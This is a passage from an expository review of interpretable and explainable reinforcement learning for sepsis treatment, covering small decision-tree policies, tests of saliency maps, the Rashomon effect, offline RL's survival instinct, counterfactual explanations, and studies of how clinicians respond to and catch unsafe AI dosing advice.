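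The results are also less encouraging for offline learning. Kohler and colleagues found that plain copying of the expert's decisions did worse than loops like VIPER's on both the control tasks and the robots. Of these methods, however, a hospital could safely use only plain copying.

### Measuring how hard a policy is to follow

Researchers need a measure of understanding to tell whether small policies are easier to understand. Kohler and colleagues wanted one that didn't require a new study with people for every policy, so they used two proxies, one for each of Lipton's senses of simulatability. The time a policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of following a single decision, and the size of its program in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

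The way programmers write a policy can distort both measures. A short command may call a software library that does thousands of calculations. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, writing out every operation in order, and ran all the programs on the same processors. Without this step, policies of the same type got similar scores even when some were much larger than others.

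One unfolded policy controls a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. With x as its position and v as its velocity, the program calculates three scores:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left}&=0.969x-30.830v+0.575\\ \text{do nothing}&=-0.205x+22.592v-0.630\\ \text{push right}&=-0.763x+8.237v+0.054\end{aligned}$$

The policy then takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 with the car standing still, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at 0.01, the scores become 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce these decisions. It takes more thought to see that the policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, and neither running time nor program size measures that kind of understanding.

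On the control tasks, trees were faster than networks, but networks could have shorter programs than trees with a similar number of parameters. For example, a balanced tree with 128 end points contains 127 tests but uses only seven of them for any one decision. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units and four outputs has only 76 parameters, but it uses all of them every time. A nurse checking one dose would prefer the tree, while a regulator reading the whole policy might find the network shorter, though perhaps not easier to understand.

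No type of policy was best on every task. On LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, a small network gave the best trade-off between reward and simplicity by either measure, while a tree gave the best trade-off on Pong. Simplifying the policy up to a point didn't reduce the reward on LunarLander, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that forcing a policy to be simple can help it generalize, much as a statistical model with fewer terms may predict better.

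They also examined which features of a task best predict how simple a good policy can be. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for program size. These percentages come from only 16 tasks, and part of the effect arises because a linear policy needs a weight for each combination of variable and action. For Seaquest, which has 180 variables and 18 actions, that means 3,240 weights, even if most of the variables are irrelevant.

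Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against earlier studies with people, which had found trees easier to understand than models based on equations, but they didn't test people themselves. Running time probably understates the advantage of trees, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, while a person can compare 63 with 65 at a glance but needs much longer to multiply 0.969 by 0.482. Program size also doesn't reflect whether a variable is familiar to doctors, as blood pressure is, or unknown to them.

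### Questions that are hard to answer about a network

People often want answers to questions about a policy rather than to read the policy itself. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, treat one type of model as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer such questions about it more efficiently. They compare decision trees, linear rules (which add up weighted inputs and check whether the total passes a threshold) and neural networks. All take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to give a vasopressor.

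| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

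"Easy" means that a method can answer the question in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method this fast works for every case, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The network is hard on all four questions, so it is never easier than the tree. Trees and linear rules are each easier than the other on one question, so neither is more interpretable overall.

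The third row shows that even a readable tree can give a misleading reason. Suppose a tree first checks whether lactate is high, then on both branches gives a vasopressor exactly when blood pressure is low. For a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, the path through the tree includes both conditions, but low blood pressure alone guarantees the decision. Anyone would notice this in such a small tree, but in a large one, removing every unnecessary reason can be hard even for a computer.

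Barceló and colleagues also show that, under a further assumption, questions about deeper networks can be harder to answer than questions about shallower ones. Their smallest example compares networks with six and 36 layers, so the result doesn't cover the DSRL actors, which have three layers counting the output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to whole models.

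Kohler and colleagues found a practical counterpart to these results. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether a network would ever choose an action in one range when the state was in another. A useful question of this kind is whether a spacecraft close to the ground would ever push itself downwards. When the answer was "never", the time needed to prove it rose steeply with the size of the network.

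These are worst-case results, so small problems may still be manageable. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million combinations, and a computer could try them all. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to measure human understanding, and a person may need weeks to answer a question that a computer answers quickly.

More importantly, the theory compares models of similar size rather than models that behave in the same way. For example, suppose a rule outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of its 20 inputs are "yes". A small network can follow this rule, but a decision tree needs about a million end points. Questions about that tree are "easy" only relative to its size. So the results favour trees only where a reasonably small tree can represent the policy.

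### Mazes that a shallow tree can solve

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that for one type of problem a shallow tree is as good as any policy. An agent moves one step at a time on a grid with box-shaped obstacles and tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. For a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, they construct an optimal decision tree with a depth of order

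$$\log k+2^d$$

In two dimensions, the construction works as follows:

1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, and each crossing is a "corner".
2. Calculate the shortest distance from every corner to the goal.
3. Build a tree that finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, first in one direction and then in the other.
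4. At the end of each branch, compare the rectangle's four corners. For each corner, add the agent's distance to it and the corner's distance to the goal, and send the agent to the one with the lowest total.

This is optimal because some shortest path always leaves each rectangle at a corner. With 1,000 obstacles, there are at most 2,001 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about 22 tests and choosing the corner takes three, so a person could check any move with about 25 tests.

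The tree may be too large for a regulator to read in full. Those lines create up to four million rectangles, each with its own branches, and the theorem limits the tree's depth but not its total size. Kohler and colleagues ask how Mansour and colleagues can be sure that such trees are interpretable. A reader can follow the final comparison, but the distances from the corners to the goal come from a separate calculation that the tree doesn't show.

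The proof also assumes a known map and moves with predictable results, except for a fixed probability that the agent stays where it is. Mansour and colleagues suggest that intensive care dosing resembles a maze, with the maximum dose as an obstacle. But, as with shields, nobody has a complete map of how patients respond to each dose. The bound also roughly doubles with each added dimension, and the AI Clinician's state has 48.

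Even so, the theorem disproves the claim that the best policy is always complex. Rudin's argument for readable models was mostly about prediction, and the theorem extends part of that argument to sequences of decisions.

### What a cost limit might change

None of this evidence on small policies involves a cost limit. Kohler and colleagues measured only reward, and Barceló and colleagues studied single yes-or-no decisions. The maze's obstacles resemble a safety rule, but they only block the agent, so it never has to weigh a shorter route against a risk of harm.

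A limit on average cost could make the best policy more complex. As the earlier example with two groups of patients showed, the best policy may have to choose at random between two treatments, but an ordinary tree gives one fixed action at each end point. A tree could store probabilities instead, as Matsson and colleagues' trees do. If the policy also had to track how much of the cost allowance earlier doses had used, the tree would need another input and probably more branches. Banning certain doses would make the best policy simpler, since there would be fewer actions to choose from.

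Researchers could test this by training small trees, instead of networks, on the safe records in DSRL. Ten of the 38 tasks have no more than 20 state variables, the number in Pong, and networks trained to copy safe records met the limit on eight of those ten. The driving tasks have 261 variables and look much less promising. Polenciuc's smallest trees did badly on simulated robots even without a limit, so small trees might well fail on some of the ten tasks too. But Matsson and colleagues described sepsis patients with about 20 variables, so these tasks are close to medicine in size, if not in predictability.

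## Do the explanations describe what the policy really does?

If small trees perform too poorly, a hospital will depend on separate explanations of an opaque policy, and those explanations can sound right but be false.

Suppose a sepsis policy gives a high vasopressor dose whenever blood pressure is low, and ignores lactate. Patients with low blood pressure usually have high lactate too, so the explanation "it gave a high dose because lactate was high" fits most of its decisions. If developers test this explanation by using it to predict the policy's doses, the predictions might be right 90% of the time. If they instead change a patient's lactate, leave everything else alone and run the policy again, the dose stays the same, which shows that the explanation is wrong.

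Other explanations, such as "it avoids this dose because of the cost limit", are about training. To test one of these, developers have to remove the supposed cause (here, the cost limit), retrain the policy and see whether it still avoids the dose.

Research on language models has also found that an explanation can match what it describes without predicting the effect of an intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes a model's internal state in words, then checks the description by having another network reconstruct the state from it. Three descriptions could all pass this check even though only one correctly predicted what the model would do if someone altered the state.

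Explanations based on changing a model's inputs can also mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes methods that measure the response to tiny changes, because people usually have larger changes in mind. It also criticizes methods that make large changes, because these can create situations that were absent from the model's training data. Changing only a patient's lactate, for example, might do this.

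### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

They then tested three claims about agents that had learned two video games online, without a cost limit. They changed the game rather than blurring the screen, and observed how this affected the maps and the agents' behavior.

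In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can make a tunnel through them to reach the top rows. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness around the tunnel changed with its position. Mirroring the whole scene didn't mirror the map either.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less each time, usually because it died early, so the displayed score did affect its play. Yet the maps looked much the same however badly the agent played. The maps correctly marked the score as important but did not show how it affected play.

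The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, which would make an enemy brighter on the saliency map as it approaches. For one of the five enemies, ordinary play showed a modest correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was almost zero (−0.028). Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent and testing them with other methods.

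### Identical behaviour from different networks

Even an accurate account of what a network responds to may not explain its behaviour, because another network could behave identically while responding to different things. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrate it for policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

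Their policies drive a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Ten variables describe the state, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the passenger's destination. The study had five steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy from a complete model of the task, and record its action in every state.
2. Train 100 networks to copy those actions, changing only the random starting point.
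3. For each network, begin at the initial state, ask the network for its action, and add every state that could follow, with its probability. Repeat this for each new state until there are none left.
4. Compare the results. Two networks behave identically if they can reach the same states with the same probabilities and take the same action in each.
5. For networks that behave identically, measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each variable, combine the results over all recorded states, and rank the variables.

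The third step covers every run that could happen. Watching the taxi drive would not have been enough, because new passengers appear at random, so one policy can produce very different runs, and two different policies can look alike for a long time.

Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and were certain to complete the five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups that failed at least some of the time. The 82 ranked the variables in many different ways. Gross and colleagues list 21 of these networks, which have nine different rankings between them, and each of the remaining 61 apparently had its own.

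The listed rankings are more alike than one would expect from those numbers. The same five variables take the top five places in all 21, and fuel, for example, is always second or third. Most of the variation is among the five least important variables.

A more serious problem is that the top variable in every listed ranking is "done", which presumably marks the end of the task. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a choice to make, so it can't be the reason for any turn the taxi takes. The ranking may correctly describe how the network would respond if someone changed that variable, without explaining why the taxi behaves as it does.

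The differences inside the networks affected performance once the task changed. The table shows how likely five of the matching policies were to complete more jobs than they had trained for.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
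| Majority vote of all five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No test with five jobs could have distinguished these policies. But the study doesn't show that the rankings could have distinguished them either, and it leaves the link between rankings and later failures to future work. It proves that the networks differ internally, but it doesn't show that saliency describes the difference correctly.

Two networks trained on the same hospital records might likewise recommend the same dose for every ordinary patient, while the chart for one attributes the dose to blood pressure and the chart for the other to lactate. Both charts could be accurate. Predicting how the system will treat an unusual patient requires the chart for the network in use, but an explanation of why ordinary patients get this dose should hold for both networks. Shapley values can provide such an explanation if developers calculate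 them only from the doses a policy gives to the patients it normally sees, because the values would then be the same for both networks.

Disagreement can be much greater on real data. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models on real driving scenes to predict a car's action from the objects around it. They measured how closely models of similar accuracy agreed on the ranking of features, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Agreement averaged 0.32 among 100 tree-based models and 0.07 among 32 neural networks. These models were not policies. They also sometimes made different predictions, so some of the disagreement may have been justified.

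More data may help. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared well-performing prediction models on five public datasets. The models' explanations varied greatly with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the number grew. A hospital has far more than 128 records in total, but often fewer for a rare dose in one kind of patient, which is where a doctor would most want an explanation.

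### Safe behaviour without a cost limit

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies with offline methods after replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers or its negative. Many of the resulting policies still behaved well.

One task uses a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. If the reward were reversed, the robot would do best by falling over at once. The table shows the results for ATAC, a pessimistic offline method, trained on records from a mediocre policy. A score of 100 is roughly expert level, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

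| Source of the behaviour | Score | Average steps before the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded policy | 44.3 | 457 |
| Copying the records | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, reversed reward | 91.5 | 998 |

Pessimism is half of the reason. It leads the policy to avoid not only unrecorded actions but also recorded ones that lead to unrecorded situations later. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

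$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\tilde R(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C_\mu(\tau)]\le 0$$

R̃ is the reward recorded in the data, whether or not it is correct, and C_μ counts the steps at which the policy does something absent from the data. This problem has the same form as the constrained problem that safe methods try to solve, but its cost term measures departures from the data rather than harm.

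The other half is what the recordings contain. A recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings are those in which it hopped well. To stay within the data for 1,000 steps, the policy has to hop as the robot did in those recordings.

The researchers also deleted the recorded falls before training on wrong rewards, since otherwise a policy could fall and still be within the data. On these records the deletion made little difference, since ATAC with the true reward scored 88.1 without the falls. On records of random movement, ATAC surprisingly scored higher with a reward of zero (22.6) than with the true reward (5.6), but the deletion explains most of that gap, because the true reward without the falls gave 18.8. The researchers also tuned each method's pessimism by checking the true score in the simulator, so the true reward still influenced the results somewhat.

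The effect does not hold for some methods and some records. CQL, another popular offline method, scored 81.4 on a walking task with the true reward and 2.0 with a reward of zero. When the hopping records came from many different policies, reversing the reward cut ATAC's score from 101.5 to 48.1, because there were more ways to stay within the data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also reports that offline methods largely ignore the reward when all the records come from experts. It includes a policy trained on zero reward as a baseline, an easy check that more studies could copy.

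Li and colleagues ran a similar test for safety on 16 robot tasks from DSRL. They deleted every step that had a cost, then trained ordinary offline methods without a cost critic or cost limit. One of these methods, ATAC, stayed within the benchmark's limit on nine tasks. The best specialized safe method for each task, excluding imitation methods, stayed within the limit on seven. But on the four "circle" tasks, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit.

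For those nine policies, "it avoided this because of the cost limit" would be false. They avoided the harmful steps because the developers had removed those steps from the records and the policies stayed close to what remained. The cause can be harder to find when a method has both a cost limit and pessimism. Suppose a high dose has a predicted benefit of 10 and a low dose 8, and the method deducts 3 points from the high dose for predicted harm and 3 because it is rare in the records. Either deduction alone would be enough to make the low dose score higher.

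| Deductions in use | Score of high dose | Score of low dose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and rarity | 4 | 8 | Low |
| Rarity only | 7 | 8 | Low |
| Harm only | 7 | 8 | Low |
| Neither | 10 | 8 | High |

Removing only the cost or only the pessimism changes nothing here, because either is enough to rule out the high dose. Developers would have to retrain with all four combinations of the two, several times each, because random starting points also change policies.

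The survival instinct can also preserve unfair treatment. If doctors gave too little treatment to some group of patients, the policy may do the same even if the reward values everyone's survival equally. Li and colleagues warn that developers can't easily correct such a bias by changing the reward. The explanation "the system aims to save every patient" could then be misleading about the policy even though it describes the reward accurately.

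### What another dose would have done

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates two "what if" questions. The first is which change in the situation would have led the policy to act differently, and the second is which other action would have led to a better outcome. Developers can answer the first by running the network on altered inputs. The second is about the patient, and a family is more likely to ask it.

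Suppose doses A and B each save half of all patients like Anna, who received A and died. B would not have saved her if the same patients respond to both doses, but it would have if B works for exactly those patients in whom A fails. We couldn't tell these cases apart even with data from a perfect trial, because nobody can receive both doses at the same moment. The chance that B would have saved her could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

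The range is narrower when the odds are better. If B saves 90% of such patients, then out of 100, A fails in 50 and B in only 10, so B would save at least 40 of the 50 in whom A fails. Anna's chance would then have been at least 80%.

According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), most researchers get a single answer by assuming one particular causal model, which can make the explanation unreliable. Without such assumptions, the range of possible answers is often too wide to be useful, and it widens further over several decisions. The paper therefore adds two weaker assumptions, which Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also use in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. One is that the outcome would have changed only if the other action made some different outcome relatively more likely. When treatments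 A and B each save half of patients, this implies that Anna would have died anyway. A doctor might well disagree, since some patients who don't respond to one treatment do respond to another.

B's success rate is also only an estimate. If few patients in the records received B, the true rate might be 60% instead of 90%, and the lowest possible figure for Anna would fall from 80% to 20%. Lally and colleagues account for both kinds of uncertainty by calculating the range of answers over every causal model that meets their assumptions and every set of probabilities the data allow. They then look for the fewest changes of action that would have led to the desired outcome under all of these models and probabilities. For a rarely recorded dose, there may be no such set of changes.

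Like Matsson and colleagues, they assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients look the same in the records, but 50 of them look worse at the bedside. Doctors give those 50 the high dose, and 20 survive. They give the other 50 the low dose, and 40 survive. The high dose may have halved the patients' chances, or it may have saved 20 people who would otherwise have died. The records are identical in both cases, so more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

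*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when there are hidden causes, environments that respond differently to a new policy can produce the same recorded data. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) considers bias from hidden causes likely whenever researchers have access to neither the environment nor the policy that produced the records. An online learner is less exposed to this bias because it chooses its own actions from the state it observes. AOC's residual can show a doctor that a case is unlike anything in the records, but it can't reveal a hidden cause.

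### When a rough account is good enough

Defenders of approximate explanations can reply that a developer looking for faults doesn't need a perfect account. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make random changes to a policy's actions while it runs and fit a simplified causal model of how the changes affect the total reward. On tasks including robot table tennis, the simplified models revealed biases and ways the policies failed. Like VIPER, the method has to run the policy, so a hospital would need a simulator.

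An inaccurate explanation can still be useful if someone can check what it suggests against the policy itself. If a saliency method suggests that the dose depends on the time of day, a developer can change the time and run the network again. If the suggestion is wrong, the developer loses only a few hours. Even xSRL's graphs, which got about two in three of the safe agents' actions wrong, helped most people pick out the safer of two agents.

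A rough explanation is much less useful for showing that a policy has no faults. If it is wrong about 5% of decisions, the dangerous ones may be among them, so a regulator can't rely on it to rule out dangerous decisions. A doctor has a similar problem because they can't try the dose first to check whether the explanation is right.

After a death, investigators need to find the actual cause because the remedy depends on it. If the cost function ruled out a dose that would have helped, the designers should rewrite the function. If the dose was missing from the records, a new cost function won't help and the hospital needs more evidence. An explanation that fits every decision today may also stop fitting when the hospital admits a different kind of patient, just as the matching taxi policies diverged on the sixth job.

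## Do explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can describe a policy accurately without helping anyone. A doctor may have no time to read it, or may read it and prescribe the same dose as before. Studies of whether explanations help often fail to separate four outcomes: people may get better at predicting what a system will do, trust it more, make better decisions with it, or catch its unsafe advice. A doctor might correctly predict that a system will recommend a high vasopressor dose without knowing whether the dose is right, and trusting the system more is harmful when the dose is dangerous.

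*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that researchers should measure whether explanations change what people do. For sepsis, a study would also need to measure whether prescriptions improve, since an explanation could make them worse.

### Predicting what a system will do

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it repeatedly had to choose one of four parts of a map to attack. The agent had learned online, without a cost limit. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's predictions for each type of reward, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's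 choice, then saw the choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Their predictions were no better overall, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At one of these, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

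Because the explanations came after the predictions, the experiment tested only whether people could apply them to later decisions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead gave people an explanation of the agent's current move and asked them to predict the next one. Their method distils the agent into a decision tree, then has a language model turn the relevant path through the tree into a few sentences. The 29 participants were university students, and the agents were simulated rescue workers that followed hand-written rules.

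The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as without any. If 40% of predictions had been right without an explanation, about 73% would have been right with one. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by a human expert.

The study by Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that the language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour instead of a path through the tree. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations. Together, the two ratios suggest that the example-based explanations left people worse at predicting than no explanation did. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds, and they couldn't reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts. The study used models of the GPT-4 generation. Newer models may invent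 less, but the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to notice.

Explanations written by language models also did well in two other studies. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain agents. Evaluators predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from its explanations than from those of models trained in other ways. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people preferred written summaries of an agent's behaviour to video summaries, and identified agents at least as well from the written summaries as from the videos.

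People can predict an agent's next action without knowing its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents online to play Ms. Pacman, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

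| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People clearly did better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw the video, which is some support for explaining decisions with recorded cases. With the forecast, they did well only on the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only its rewards were negative and people could recognize it from the minus sign. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

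The Ms. Pacman participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered far fewer questions correctly with it. Those who were "very confident" when using the description were right only 20.8% of the time. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) strongly agreed that its explanations were reliable and helped them understand the agents, but they could have been just as overconfident.

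Some newer experiments measure understanding and trust separately. In *ReShap* (2026), people work out an agent's action from a readable policy in one task and rate their trust in the agent in another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, then tested whether they could find the cause of an agent's mistakes.

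### How doctors respond to the AI Clinician

None of those agents learned offline, and none of the participants were experts in the agent's task. In two studies, intensive care clinicians received real recommendations from the AI Clinician, which learned offline but has no cost limit and isn't readable.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients, some without extra information and others with one of three kinds. The table shows how much the average doses differed from those doctors chose for the same patients without extra information.

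| Extra information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI Clinician's advice significantly changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation made no further difference. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher didn't follow the advice more closely.

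However, the explanation was a poor one. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average for the AI Clinician's group of similar patients. This helps show why the patient belongs in the group, but not why the group should get a particular dose. Several doctors said the listed variables made little physiological sense. The result is good evidence against this kind of explanation, but much weaker evidence against reward decomposition or a readable decision tree.

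Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and observed 24 clinicians as they thought aloud about four real patients. They chose moments when the system's recommendation differed from the most common treatment. Each clinician decided about one patient without advice, one with a plain recommendation, one with a chart of the variables that determined the patient's group, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments by their predicted value and how often doctors had used them.

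Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of variables than when it came alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. With only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the four versions in the same order, so practice could account for some of the differences in ratings.

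Only two of the 24 accepted some part of every recommendation, and seven never let the advice affect their decisions. Three others accepted each recommendation entirely or dismissed it. The remaining 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, such as accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or postponing part of the treatment. One of them changed a planned treatment after seeing that few doctors had used it.

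Neither study could show whether explanations led to better decisions, because nobody knows the right dose for a given patient. The studies measured only how much the advice changed doctors' decisions. Some clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted a randomized trial of the system before they would trust it. But if doctors in the trial don't trust the system enough to follow its advice, the trial will show little about how good that advice is.

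### Catching unsafe advice

Human oversight, which some laws require, is useful only if the person in charge can recognize bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors could do this in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the prescription. They also said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended treatment.

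The researchers invented the recommendations, and two of the six shown to each doctor were unsafe, with an extreme overdose or underdose. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract says that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a second opinion. Doctors let about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations through without question, and they would probably miss more if the advice were only slightly wrong. When the nurse argued for following unsafe advice, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let it go ahead.

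Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the system rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important variables, and the three most influential training cases. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 704 times when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe. For each explanation, the average rose only from 75 to 94. The paper concludes that the explanations didn't clearly "rescue" doctors from bad advice.

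The experiment was not a fair test of that. A patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they could not have exposed the error. The study also had no group without explanations, so nobody knows whether doctors would have caught more or fewer unsafe doses without them. The increase from 75 to 94 may have been real, but the study had too few doctors to detect a difference of that size.

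The doctors' ratings suggest that past cases may be a poor way to explain doses. The doctors rated the explanations as a whole 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the training cases only 1.4. Those cases were mostly text and came from a fictional system, so real patients' charts might be more useful.

More direct evidence that people rely too much on bad advice comes from outside reinforcement learning. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. In a third experiment, on a non-medical task, people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, and a poor explanation had as much effect as a good one. The experimenters suggest that people were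 reassured by having an explanation at all and didn't judge its content.

Explanations may work better when users can check them immediately. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports such a benefit for chest X-rays. If a system reports a shadow in one part of the lung, the doctor can look there. But a doctor can't use a patient's chart to confirm that a dose will lower the patient's risk of death, because that depends on what happens later.

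### Little time and many steps

Explanations also take effort to use. Doctors in the computer-based study spent only about 80 seconds on each patient. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, clinicians rated cases significantly harder when they saw the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no advice, by about one point on a seven-point scale. One clinician spent time guessing why the system had used a kidney measurement instead of the measure of pressure in the veins near the heart that they had expected. That effort could be worthwhile if it led the doctor to notice something important, but for the seven clinicians who never followed the advice, it mostly added doubt.

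Explaining a sequence of doses is harder still. A dose's predicted benefit depends on the system also choosing the later doses, so the prediction no longer applies when a doctor postpones part of the treatment. One clinician planned to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. None of the charts would have shown how that plan affected the predicted benefit.

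The four-hour intervals made this worse. Several clinicians weren't comfortable committing to a risky treatment for that long, because they normally give some fluid and check the patient again within an hour or two. An explanation that compared giving both drugs now with giving one after the other would fit the way they work better. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest building such comparisons into future systems.

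Eleven of the 24 clinicians also said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. An explanation of how a policy used the recorded data can't give them the result of a test that nobody has done yet.

### Explanations for developers and auditors

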